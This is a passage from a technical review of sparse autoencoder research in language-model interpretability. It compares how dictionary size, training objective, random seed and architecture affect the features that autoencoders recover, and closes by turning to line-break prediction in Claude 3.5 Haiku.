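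The mathematics of these tasks also supplies natural candidates for the parts, because, as Wu and colleagues point out, a representation of a finite group decomposes into irreducible ones in only one way. Researchers still have to choose the right group. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) studies networks trained to multiply modulo p. These networks had seemed to use nearly every frequency because researchers had analysed them with the frequencies suited to addition. With those suited to multiplication, only a few are needed, and the network turns out to multiply by adding logarithms. Modulo 5, for instance, 3 is 2³ and 4 is 2², so adding the exponents gives their product as 2⁵, which is 2. Both sets of frequencies can describe the weights exactly, but the second gives a far shorter description and reveals the algorithm.

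Most tasks, including predicting text, have no such theorem. Even for modular addition, the theorem picks out only the plane in which each frequency's circle lies, not individual directions within it. One can measure angles on the circle from any starting point, and each starting point gives a different pair of cosine and sine directions. The neurons don't single out a pair either, since Yip and colleagues found their phases spread around the whole circle. The natural unit here is therefore the circle, and the choice of two directions to describe it is a convention.

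## Sparse autoencoders of different sizes

Group theory gave us a natural way to divide modular addition into parts, but we have no theorem for identifying the features of a language model. Researchers usually look for them with a sparse autoencoder, and must choose its number of latents in advance. If the model has one correct set of features, this choice should matter less as autoencoders get larger, since a large enough one has room for all of them.

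In 2023, Anthropic researchers trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons and made a similar conjecture. They supposed that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an idealised set of "true features", with related features close together in activation space. A dictionary too small to separate related features would cover each cluster with one broad latent. If so, a small dictionary summarises a large one in less detail, and the exact number of latents isn't very important.

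### From one base64 latent to many

The researchers' main example was base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. In the dictionary of 512 latents, one latent seemed to cover all base64 text. The dictionary of 4,096 had three base64 latents. One was active mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The third responded to base64 strings that decode into readable text, a pattern the researchers didn't see at first. The dictionary of 16,384 had many more base64 latents.

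This feature splitting matches differences in what the model predicts. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Neighbouring digits usually end up in the same token, so the token after a group of digits is unlikely to start with another digit. The latent for digits therefore raises the probability of a digit much less than the latent for letters does.

Other splits were harder to interpret. One dictionary had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to the word "the", each in a different context. The model may represent "the" and "physics" separately, in which case the SAE combined them because its training favors using few latents at once. Or the model may have a single feature for "the" in physics text, which would allow sharper predictions than adding a general preference for words that follow "the" to a general preference for physics words. Anthropic's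 researchers thought the second explanation was true to some extent. They also found that the latents didn't divide neatly like the branches of a tree, because some latents in the larger dictionaries seemed to merge several broader ones.

### What a larger dictionary adds

Leask and colleagues tested the idea of a blurred summary with a method they call SAE stitching. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, doubling in size from 768 to 98,304 latents. They also used two published SAEs, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, for Gemma 2 2B, a larger model from Google.

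Stitching adds a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measures how the reconstruction error changes. Suppose an activation contains a direction with strength 1. If the smaller SAE misses this direction, the added latent reduces the squared error along it from 1 to 0. If the smaller SAE already supplies 0.9 of it through other latents, adding the latent brings the total to 1.9 and raises the squared error from 0.01 to 0.81. Leask and colleagues call a latent a "novel latent" if it adds missing information and a "reconstruction latent" if it repeats what the smaller SAE already has.

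Testing every combination would have taken too much computation, so they classified the latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A latent counted as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 for GPT-2, or below 0.4 for Gemma.

For example, the SAE with 1,536 latents has one for the phrase "make sure", and the closest latents in the SAE with 768 have a similarity to it of only about 0.3. When the "make sure" latent is active, the larger SAE's error is 0.29 higher than on other inputs, while the smaller SAE's is 0.59 higher. By the 0.7 similarity threshold, 657 of the 1,536 latents are novel, and adding them to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%.

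Small SAEs therefore leave some information out altogether, which is worse than describing it coarsely. The largest SAE was probably incomplete too, since doubling the dictionary from 49,152 to 98,304 latents still reduced the error from 1.21 to 1.14. However, some of that reduction may have come from finer versions of existing latents.

The boundary between the two groups is partly a matter of convention. Leask and colleagues chose the thresholds after exploring the data. A GPT-2 latent with a similarity of 0.69, for example, counts as novel even though nearly half of its squared length lies along a single existing latent. But the improvement in reconstruction doesn't depend on the choice of thresholds.

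Adding reconstruction latents without removing anything would represent the same information twice. Leask and colleagues instead linked latents whose similarity exceeded the threshold and exchanged whole linked groups. They could move gradually from the SAE with 768 latents to the one with 12,288 by adding novel latents and then exchanging groups. The exchanges almost always reduced the number of latents active at once. According to the main text, they also reduced the error on average, but according to an appendix, they generally increased it. An earlier post, *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, had combined latents from several SAEs into a "Frankenstein" dictionary. This dictionary performed better than ordinary SAEs with as many latents, but the comparison wasn't quite fair because it tended to have more latents active.

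Some reconstruction latents were similar to several latents in the smaller SAE. Combining latents would produce this, but splitting a broad latent into narrower ones would not.

### Why the penalty favours "blue square"

The earlier example of three colours and three shapes, which Leask and colleagues take from Smith (2024), in *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, shows how much an SAE saves by combining latents. Let c be the direction for blue and s the direction for square, both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. On a blue square, the activation is c + s. The dictionary of six separate latents rebuilds it as

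c + s = 1 × c + 1 × s

and the sum of the latents' activations, known as the L1 cost, is 2. The dictionary of nine compounds rebuilds it as

c + s = √2 × (c + s)/√2

where (c + s)/√2 is a direction of length 1. The L1 cost is now √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are exact, so the dictionary of compounds has the lower loss however small the weight on the penalty.

The same reasoning applies to k attributes with v possible values each. Separate latents require a dictionary of kv and have a cost of k on every input. Compounds require vᵏ latents and have a cost of √k. With ten values per attribute:

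| Attributes | Separate latents | Compound latents | Cost with separate latents | Cost with compounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 20 | 100 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 30 | 1,000 | 3 | 1.73 |
| 4 | 40 | 10,000 | 4 | 2 |

A larger dictionary can contain more combinations. If a dictionary has only one spare latent, using it for the most common combination reduces the average penalty most. For example, if half of all inputs are blue squares, a "blue square" latent reduces the average penalty from 2 to 1.71. The contents of a dictionary therefore depend on its size and on how often features occur together in the training text. The post *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* had warned that the penalty could lead SAEs to learn common combinations instead of individual features.

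As with the activation (3, 1), the penalty is lowest when each data point has its own latent pointing in its direction, because by the triangle inequality the penalty for an exact reconstruction is at least the activation's length. A commenter on the same post doubted that an ordinary SAE could learn this solution, because unless all activations had the same length, each latent would also respond to nearby directions. That may stop real SAEs from memorising every input, but the penalty still pushes them towards compounds.

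These compounds may be mistakes. In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) trained a network to store four features in two dimensions. Every input contained either x₁ or x₂, and either y₁ or y₂. The network stored x₁ and x₂ at opposite ends of one axis and y₁ and y₂ at opposite ends of the other, but the SAEs mostly learned the diagonals, which stand for pairs such as x₂ with y₁. This happened whether the two features in a pair always had the same strength or varied in strength independently.

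Commenters argued that the SAEs had not failed. When the strengths were equal, every activation lay on a diagonal, so the diagonals were the natural description of the data. One of the researchers agreed that the true features of that dataset were not the ones he had intended. When the strengths were independent, the activations filled a square, but one still could not tell from them which directions the experimenters had started from. Calling "blue square" a compound requires further evidence, such as colours and shapes also occurring apart, or later layers using them separately.

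### Taking "Einstein" apart

If large SAEs contain compound latents, one can try to split these into their parts. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE to reconstruct the decoder directions of their 49,152-latent SAE instead of the network's activations. This meta-SAE has 2,304 meta-latents, of which an average of four are active for each latent of the original SAE.

The latent for Albert Einstein, for instance, breaks down into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system breaks down into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems, and Californian cities.

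To check whether such lists were informative, Leask and colleagues gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's active meta-latents and asked it to choose the latent from five candidates. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected from guessing. But the four wrong candidates were random, so identifying the general topic would often have been enough.

The meta-SAE explains 55.47% of the variance of the decoder directions. The rest may include something specific to Einstein that scientists, Germans and famous people don't share. A better meta-SAE might also explain more of the variance, because this one had only 49,152 directions to learn from. So we can't yet conclude that the Einstein latent is only the sum of its listed parts.

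The meta-latents also closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents. When the researchers replaced the meta-SAE's directions with the most similar ones from an ordinary SAE of similar size and retrained the meta-SAE's encoder, its performance fell only slightly. This is good evidence that the latents of large SAEs are partly new combinations of those found in smaller ones.

Leask and colleagues concluded that no single size is likely to provide canonical units for every task, and recommended trying several sizes and using whichever works best. In their tests, how dictionary size affected a single latent's ability to identify a property, such as the sentiment of a review, varied between datasets. Larger dictionaries tended to be worse for removing one concept without disturbing others, though the decline was not steady. They were unsure whether canonical units exist at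 all. They studied only two models and no very large SAEs, and their results concern the units found with a particular training objective, so a different objective might still yield a unique set.

### Are meta-latents any more atomic?

The meta-SAE is itself an SAE whose size someone chose. With a larger dictionary, it could have a single latent for "famous scientist", and with a smaller one it might merge science with astronomy. Its design limits the average number of active latents directly instead of penalizing the sum of their activations, but this still favors descriptions that use few latents. One could train another SAE on the meta-latents' directions, and the method has no rule for when to stop. The similarity to the SAE with 3,072 latents also suggests that the meta-latents are not the most basic features, since nobody supposes that an SAE of that size has found those.

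Also, a feature may not have parts just because its direction does. Anthropic explained clusters of latents by saying that features with similar effects on the output have similar directions. The letter and digit latents for base64 both predict more base64, so their directions should overlap. A meta-SAE could represent the overlap as a meta-latent for "base64" even if the model treated letters and digits as two basic features with similar effects. The decomposition of Einstein fits this explanation as well as it fits the view that the model builds Einstein from simpler concepts. To decide between them, we would need to find out whether later layers respond to the "scientist" part of the direction separately from the rest.

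### Latents with gaps

An SAE needs extra latents to represent compounds, but the sparsity penalty can distort its dictionary even without extra latents. Suppose a model represents the property "starts with S" along one direction, p, and the word "snake" along a perpendicular one, w. "Snake" always starts with S, so its activation is p + w. If the SAE has one latent for each direction, both are active on "snake" and the penalty is 2. The SAE can lower the penalty to 1.41, and still reconstruct the activation exactly, by changing the "snake" latent's direction to (p + w)/√2 and keeping the "starts with S" latent inactive on this word.

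Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *A Is for Absorption*, called this feature absorption. They proved that the penalty decreases steadily as the narrower latent takes over more of the broader property. In the example, if the "snake" latent takes over a share δ of p, the cost is

(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

which is 2 with no absorption, 1.62 at one half and 1.41 when absorption is complete.

Chanin and colleagues tested many SAEs on identifying the first letter of a token, a task with known answers. Latents that seemed to stand for a letter failed to respond to some tokens beginning with it. Changing the SAE's size or sparsity was not enough to solve the problem. This makes sense, since both solutions in the example use two latents.

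*SAEBench* (Karvonen et al., 2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, describes how a "starts with S" latent might respond to 95% of the right tokens and miss the other 5% for no apparent reason. Anthropic had seen something similar in 2023, when its latent for Arabic script missed five examples of the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the") and another latent specific to Arabic script was active in exactly those places.

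It is harder to defend absorption than splitting as a discovery about the network. "Starts with S, except for snake" would be a strange basic feature, and in the example we know that the network represents the whole property. But the version with a gap scores better on the SAE's training objective. So even if every SAE learned the same dictionary, it could be wrong about the network's features.

### Nested dictionaries

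*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann et al., 2025) introduces Matryoshka SAEs, which address this by changing the training objective. The latents have a fixed order, and the SAE must reconstruct each activation several times, first from a short initial segment of the list and then from longer and longer ones. Each segment contains the shorter ones, like the Russian dolls that give the method its name. The researcher either fixes the segment lengths in advance or draws them at random during training.

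The "snake" example shows how this discourages absorption. Suppose the first segment contains only the "starts with S" latent and the second contains both latents. Without absorption, the "starts with S" latent is active on "snake", so the first reconstruction is p, which misses only w and has a squared error of 1. With absorption, that latent is inactive, so the first reconstruction is zero and has an error of 2. The second reconstruction is exact in both cases. The loss is the sum of the two errors plus λ times the penalty, which comes to 1 + 2λ without absorption and 2 + 1.41λ with it. Absorption therefore lowers the loss only if λ is above about 1.7, whereas in an ordinary SAE it does so at any positive λ.

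*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes Matryoshka sparse autoencoders as the best or nearly the best on tests of identifying properties, removing chosen concepts and removing spurious correlations. Their performance also held steady or improved as dictionaries grew. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026), which applies the method to recommendation data, reports that in earlier work on language models it significantly reduced absorption and produced fewer compounds, but made reconstruction slightly worse.

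*Attribution-Guided Distillation* notes that nested training doesn't guarantee that the same useful latents will appear at different levels of sparsity or in different training runs. The training objective also determines the order of the latents, so a nested SAE will put broad latents first whether or not the network itself organises its features into levels. The improvement on tests is therefore better evidence for a hierarchy than the order is.

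Another proposed repair is to correct the number of latents active at once. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues that this number has a correct value for a given model and training text, and is not just a trade-off between sparsity and error. If it is too low, the SAE mixes correlated features to improve its reconstruction. If it is too high, the SAE can find other solutions that also mix features. The paper proposes a measure for finding the right value. The measure found it in toy models with known features, and in language models it agreed with the value at which latents best identified known properties. This would remove one arbitrary choice, but it doesn't determine how many latents the dictionary should have. Chanin and colleagues' results also suggest that absorption would remain.

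### Does splitting reflect a real hierarchy?

Splitting may look arbitrary only because we expect features to form a flat list. Concepts often come in levels, such as animal, dog and greyhound. If a network represents all of these, SAEs of different sizes may be describing it at different levels. A single correct decomposition could still exist, but it would be the whole hierarchy rather than any one level.

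The latents for base64 and for "the" both support this reply. A latent for "the" in general mathematical text raised the probability of words such as "denominator" and "remainder". In a larger dictionary, a latent for "the" in machine learning text raised the probability of "dataset" and "classifier" instead. The dictionaries were trained only to reconstruct activations, so the match with the model's predictions is some evidence that the distinction exists in the model.

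But the match doesn't show whether the narrower latent is basic or a compound. In a one-layer model, a direction's effects on the output are approximately linear. Adding the "the" direction to the "machine learning" direction would therefore also raise the probability of "dataset", which is likely both after "the" and in text about machine learning. A stronger test would be whether the narrow latent's effect differs from the sum of the effects of "the" and "machine learning". If it does, the broader latents leave out something in the model.

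A hierarchy also doesn't explain every difference between smaller and larger dictionaries. Novel latents such as "make sure" have no parent in the smaller dictionary. Compounds have several parents, which could fit a network of overlapping categories but not a simple tree. A latent with an arbitrary gap doesn't correspond to any level of a sensible hierarchy.

It is also unclear which level would be atomic. Smith asks whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of the breeds, and doubts that the world divides naturally into simple concepts. Splitting might never reach a last stage. Anthropic's researchers suggested that some features may be continuous, in which case no finite list of directions would describe them uniquely, and asking for the "correct number of features" might not be well-posed.

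Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, avoid this problem by defining atomicity relative to a chosen way of explaining the model. A unit is atomic if explanations of that kind don't divide it further. They then ask for a one-to-one match between latents and concepts at a stated level of detail. An SAE with fewer latents than concepts has to omit or combine some concepts, and one with more has unused or redundant latents. A separate latent for greyhounds is unnecessary for someone who wants to detect animals, but someone who studies dog breeds needs it.

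Their survey of hundreds of SAEs also gives reason for caution about the claim that sparser SAEs divide features more finely. Although the dictionaries had thousands of latents, the ten most frequently active supplied a median of 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and over 30% in some SAEs. In 17 of 18 comparisons on GPT-2 Small, sparser SAEs had more of their activation concentrated in a few latents. The latents that contributed most were also harder to interpret and more redundant. Zhang and Wang leave open whether a stronger sparsity penalty divides features more finely or mostly suppresses the weaker latents.

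If the right dictionary depends on the level of detail, then what counts as a feature depends on the question, just as what counts as a gene depends on the product in question. But the comparison holds only if specifying the level of detail determines the right dictionary, as naming the product usually determines the gene. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that nobody has a complete list of a language model's concepts at any level, so their criteria can be used to identify a bad dictionary but not to show that a good one is unique. A more direct test is to train autoencoders of the same size, changing only the random starting point, and compare their dictionaries.

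## Sparse autoencoders that differ only in their random seed

An SAE starts training from random weights, which a program generates from a number called the seed. Researchers can change the seed while keeping the network, the text, the dictionary size and the training objective the same. If these four things determine one set of features, SAEs with different seeds should learn the same latents, though perhaps in a different order.

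Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether SAEs that differ only in their random seed learn the same features, using several language models. In their main experiment, they trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of the sixth MLP layer of Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They used TopK SAEs, which keep the k most active latents on each input and set the rest to zero, so they need no sparsity penalty.

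To compare two SAEs, Paulo and Belrose matched their latents one-to-one using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose latent A₁ has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with B₁ and 0.8 with B₂, while A₂ has 0.85 with B₁ and 0.1 with B₂. Pairing A₁ with B₁ leaves A₂ with B₂, for a total of 1.0. The algorithm instead pairs A₁ with B₂ and A₂ with B₁, for a total of 1.65.

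They ran the algorithm once on the encoder weights, which determine when a latent is active, and once on the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared only if both runs gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. By this definition, the two SAEs shared only 42% of their latents. The pairs fell into two groups, close matches and largely unrelated latents, so most of the disagreement didn't come from slight differences in direction. Comparing each latent with its nearest neighbour in the other SAE instead gave almost the same share.

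Across nine seeds, about 35% of latents still appeared in only one SAE. The largest SAE, which had 131,072 latents and was trained on an MLP layer of Llama 3.1 8B, shared about 30% of its latents with a second SAE trained from another seed.

### What changes the overlap

On Pythia, the overlap fell with larger dictionaries and more active latents (higher k), and rose with longer training. It was roughly constant across the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last one. Paulo and Belrose doubt that feature absorption is the main cause of the differences between seeds, because absorption tends to increase with longer training and fewer active latents, but both changes increased the overlap.

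Overlap also depended on architecture. On GPT-2, ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, even at the same level of sparsity. Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent is active and how strongly, also overlapped more than TopK SAEs. Earlier work, including that of Leask and colleagues, had found that GPT-2 SAEs trained with different seeds shared over 90% of their latents, but it used ReLU SAEs and smaller dictionaries. The low figure for Llama is harder to interpret, because that SAE was trained on a larger model and also had more latents than the others.

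### Are the unshared latents real features?

Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each latent from examples of text that activated it. The model then used the description to guess which of 200 new examples activated the latent. Half of them did, so random guessing would score 0.5. The average score was 0.72. Latents found in more SAEs scored higher on average, but many found in only one also scored well. For example, one latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. It scored 0.865, although its assigned partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. (The researchers chose this example for its high score.)

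A good description of a feature is weak evidence that the network uses it. Heap et al. (2026) warn in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that high average interpretability scores don't guarantee that an SAE has recovered features the network learned. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained SAEs on several evaluations.

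If the unshared latents are real features, the dictionaries may be compatible despite their differences. A language model could have far more features than an SAE has latents, and each run might find a different subset of them. This could also explain why larger dictionaries overlap less. For example, if every run found the 10,000 most common features and filled its remaining latents at random from a million rare ones, two dictionaries of 20,000 latents would share about 51% of them, while two of 100,000 would share about 18%.

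Alternatively, the runs may divide the same information in different ways, as the two decompositions of (3, 1) do. Stitching could help decide between these explanations by showing whether an unshared latent adds information that the other SAE lacks, but Paulo and Belrose did not try it. As they added seeds, the share of latents unique to one SAE fell, and the curve that best fits this decline levels off above zero. This suggests that some latents would have no counterpart however many seeds were trained, though nine seeds are few for such an extrapolation.

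They conclude that an SAE provides a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a universal list of the features a model uses.

### When is a sparse dictionary unique?

Exact reconstruction alone can't determine a dictionary, but sparsity can help. Suppose every activation in a plane lies on one of three lines through the origin. A dictionary of three latents that reconstructs each activation with a single latent must then have one latent along each line. Only the order and scale of the latents can vary.

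If more than one latent can be active, even a fixed dictionary may not determine the code, which is the list of the latents' activations on an input. Take the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, −1). With two latents active, the activation (1, 1, 0) has two codes:

(1, 1, 0) = (1, 0, 0) + (0, 1, 0)

(1, 1, 0) = (0, 0, 1) + (1, 1, −1)

This happens because the four directions are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them equals zero even though the weights aren't all zero. Codes with at most k active latents are unique if every set of 2k directions is linearly independent, which is called the spark condition. To see why, suppose codes f and f′ rebuild the same activation with dictionary D. Then D(f − f′) = 0, and f − f′ has at most 2k nonzero entries. Under the spark condition, f − f′ must be zero, so the codes are the same. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve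 Feature Consistency* (2025) notes that checking the condition is NP-hard, so no known method is fast enough for large dictionaries in general.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, adapt a theorem that gives conditions for the dictionary to be unique as well, up to order and scale. In plain terms, they are:

- Every activation is an exact combination of at most k directions.
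- The dictionary satisfies the spark condition.
- The data contain enough different combinations of features, at enough different strengths.
- The dictionaries being compared have the same number of latents and the same k.

Language model activations may violate all of these conditions. SAEs always leave some reconstruction error, and nobody knows the correct number of features or the correct k. Some features never occur without another, as "snake" never occurs without "starts with S", and others are too rare to appear in many combinations. The spark condition can also fail. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that language models represent the days of the week in a two-dimensional plane. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so a dictionary with a direction for each day violates the condition if two or more latents can be active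 at once.

In practice, SAEs can need far fewer examples than the theorem uses. For a dictionary of d latents, the theorem uses k × C(d, k)² examples, where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents. With 4,096 latents and k = 40, this is more than 10¹⁹⁰. Song and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data with 16 known directions and k = 3, for which the formula gives 940,800. They used 50,000 examples, and TopK SAEs found directions with an average similarity of 0.97 to the true ones.

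Even if a unique best dictionary exists, training may not find it. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to the many local optima in the SAE's loss, which are solutions that no small change to the weights improves. A uniqueness theorem for perfect solutions doesn't apply to an SAE that stops at one of these.

Newer proofs relax some of the conditions. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) identifies the smallest set of features that fits the data, without assuming that the number of features is known. Its proof still requires the features' directions to be nearly perpendicular and limits how many features can occur in one activation. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full and unique recovery when features are so sparse that almost every activation contains at most one.

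Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, allow a small reconstruction error and check the dictionary only on combinations of latents that actually occur. They require that

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every code z that uses latents from any two observed combinations. If δ is small, the directions in such a combination are nearly perpendicular, so different codes give clearly different activations. Given sufficiently varied data, two SAEs that meet this condition must have nearly the same dictionary and codes, and any difference shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. Unlike the spark condition, this one is easy to estimate for a trained SAE.

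### Can better training make the runs agree?

Song and colleagues argue that researchers have been too pessimistic about agreement between seeds. They measure agreement by pairing the latents of two SAEs and averaging the absolute cosine similarity of the paired decoder directions. For TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 8 of Pythia 160M, they report an average of about 0.80. They also had a language model rate the similarity of paired latents' descriptions from 1 to 10. The ratings averaged 8.28 for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 and 1.71 for the least similar pairs, so latents with similar directions also seem to have similar meanings.

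An average similarity of 0.80 and Paulo and Belrose's 42% can both be correct, because they aren't directly comparable. If 60% of pairs had a similarity of 1 and the rest had 0.5, the average would be 0.80, but only 60% would pass the 0.7 threshold. Paulo and Belrose also required the encoders to agree, and used a larger dictionary on a different part of the network. Song and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement.

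The two teams do disagree about architecture. Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs among the most consistent and standard ReLU SAEs less so, while Paulo and Belrose found the opposite on GPT-2. Song and colleagues attribute the 30% overlap to standard SAEs, but it came from TopK SAEs on Llama. Choosing TopK alone is therefore not a reliable solution.

Agreement between seeds also varied among latents in the same dictionary. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs, average similarity was 0.96 for the most frequently active latents and 0.51 for the rarest. This fits the idea that each run finds the common features and a different selection of rare ones. The pattern was less regular in Paulo and Belrose's results, where the rarest latents tended to have no counterpart, but many other unshared latents were active more often than those found in every SAE.

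Runs can disagree even when each one recovers the true features well. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on artificial data with only 80 features. The best-matching latents had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true features, but agreement between runs was only 0.77. When there are more latents than features, several latents can match the same feature well, and different runs learn different latents for it.

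Nelson and colleagues tried to improve agreement by making three successive changes to the SAE. They first let latents take negative values, so that one latent could represent both a direction and its opposite (AbsTopK). They then added a penalty that pushes the dictionary towards their condition, and finally an encoder that refines the code in five steps. The table shows the similarity of paired directions and the overlap between the sets of latents active on the same input.

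| SAE | Artificial data: directions | Artificial data: active latents | Pythia 160M: directions | Pythia 160M: active latents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| AbsTopK | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| With the penalty | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| With the penalty and five-step encoder | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

The overlap is the number of latents active in both SAEs divided by the number active in either. If each SAE has 40 active latents, an overlap of 0.40 means that about 23 match. Two SAEs can therefore have similar dictionaries and still describe the same input differently. Nelson and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the dictionaries are identical, as it did with (1, 1, 0).

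The full set of changes almost eliminated the differences on artificial data. On Pythia it gave the lowest reconstruction error, but agreement was slightly worse than with plain TopK. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining problem is optimisation. Another possible cause is that Pythia's activations, unlike the artificial data, are not sparse combinations of a fixed list of directions.

Another approach restricts where the directions can point. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) compared five dictionary learning methods on four vision models in *Archetypal SAE*. Small changes to the data could significantly change an SAE's dictionary, while older dictionary methods were more stable but reconstructed the activations less well. They therefore required every direction to be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that add up to 1, and they report that this reduces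 the instability.

### Agreement that comes from the method

Consistent results can come from a method's own assumptions, as with the rule "use the neuron axes", or from a shared seed. Another team had matched latents across layers of Gemma 2 using a public collection of SAEs. Paulo and Belrose learned from the collection's developers that all of its SAEs had started from the same seed, and they think the matches probably depended on this.

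The restriction in archetypal SAEs is also an assumption. In the earlier example of coloured shapes, every activation is the sum of a colour and a shape, so any weighted average of activations also contains some shape. The direction for "blue" alone therefore can't be in the dictionary, and the closest option is an average of blue shapes. That average may be good enough for many purposes, but finding it in every run doesn't show that the network stores blue this way.

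Hindupur and colleagues argue that every SAE design assumes a geometry of concepts. A ReLU latent is active when a weighted sum of the neurons exceeds a threshold, so it can only separate activations on one side of a flat boundary from those on the other. If three concepts lie along one direction, at distances 1, 2 and 3 from the origin, a ReLU latent can pick out the concept at 3, or those at 2 and 3 together, but not the one at 2 alone. JumpReLU SAEs, which set activations below a learned threshold to zero, have the same limitation. TopK SAEs select latents by comparing them with each other, so they mostly separate concepts by angle. They also use the same number of latents for every input, which assumes that all concepts have the same number of dimensions.

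Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial clusters of points. They scored how well a single latent picked out a cluster, with 1 for a perfect detector. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs scored 1 on a cluster that a flat boundary could separate and at most 0.5 on one that it couldn't. In another test, the clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions, and TopK SAEs explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions. They then designed an SAE called SpaDE, in which each latent responds to activations close to a learned point. It scored 1 on both kinds of cluster in the first test. On activations from the vision model DINOv2, it also had the latents that best picked out individual image classes, such as French horns.

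SpaDE also makes an assumption, that distance separates concepts, and Hindupur and colleagues don't claim that SpaDE is best in general. But their results show a weakness in using agreement between seeds as a test. ReLU SAEs from every seed would fail to isolate the concept at distance 2, so their agreement would not be evidence that the network lacks it.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) distinguishes methods that treat concepts as directions from methods that treat them as points. Direction methods add up non-negative multiples of their dictionary items, while point methods take weighted averages of theirs. A direction method and a point method could each learn the same dictionary from every seed, and the two dictionaries could still fail to match.

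### Can benchmarks choose between the designs?

If several designs are each consistent, researchers could choose the one that performs best on standard tests. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked six of the measures in SAEBench by repeating them on a fixed SAE, tracking their scores during training, and comparing three of them with ground truth on synthetic data.

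Two measures did badly. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier trained on biased examples, such as a set in which all the doctors are men, and measures how much of the bias disappears when the experimenter removes the latents for gender. On the artificial data, an SAE with exactly the right features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. Targeted probe perturbation measures whether removing latents damages the classifier for one concept more than the classifiers for related concepts. At the usual setting, its scores barely correlated with how closely the SAE's directions matched the true ones. When the experimenter removed 500 latents, scores on both measures fell as the SAEs trained. These results weaken some of the evidence for Matryoshka SAEs, which did well on tests that included removing chosen concepts and spurious correlations.

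The most reliable measure tests, on 113 datasets, whether a classifier can identify a property from a few latents. But even this measure did poorly at distinguishing SAEs with small differences in design. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE from three seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores differed between the versions by clearly more than chance, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several other scores, a different version did best with each seed. This part of the audit used one language model and three seeds, so the exact shares are uncertain.

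The artificial data also can't show which geometry is right, because Chanin built the activations using 16,384 fixed directions as the true features.

### Which claims depend on the seed

Shi and colleagues distinguish six kinds of claim about a feature:

| Claim | What it requires |
| --- | --- |
| Representation | Some decoder predicts the feature better than a guess that ignores the activations |
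| Accessibility | A decoder of a stated type reads the feature's value accurately |
| Identification | A method recovers the feature's direction, apart from order, sign and scale |
| Functional substitution | The network behaves the same when reconstructions replace its activations |
| Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | The explanation predicts the effects of changes that it wasn't fitted to |

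Evidence for one of these claims need not support another. In particular, a feature's value can be accessible even if the dictionary is not identifiable.

Differences between seeds mainly weaken the claim that an SAE's latents are the network's basic units. If a latent from one run reliably detects Supreme Court citations, the activations contain that information whether or not another run has a similar latent. An engineer may also be able to use the latent's direction to change how the network handles citations. But calling the latent a basic unit is much harder to defend if an equally good SAE has no such latent. Finding it with every seed would remove that objection, but would not by itself show that the network uses the latent's direction as a unit.

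## Counting characters in a line: many features or one curve

SAEs trained with different seeds learn different dictionaries, but the dictionaries contain the same kind of unit, a direction that can be more or less active. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) described one set of activations with two kinds of unit and argued that both descriptions are correct. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, predicts line breaks in fixed-width text.

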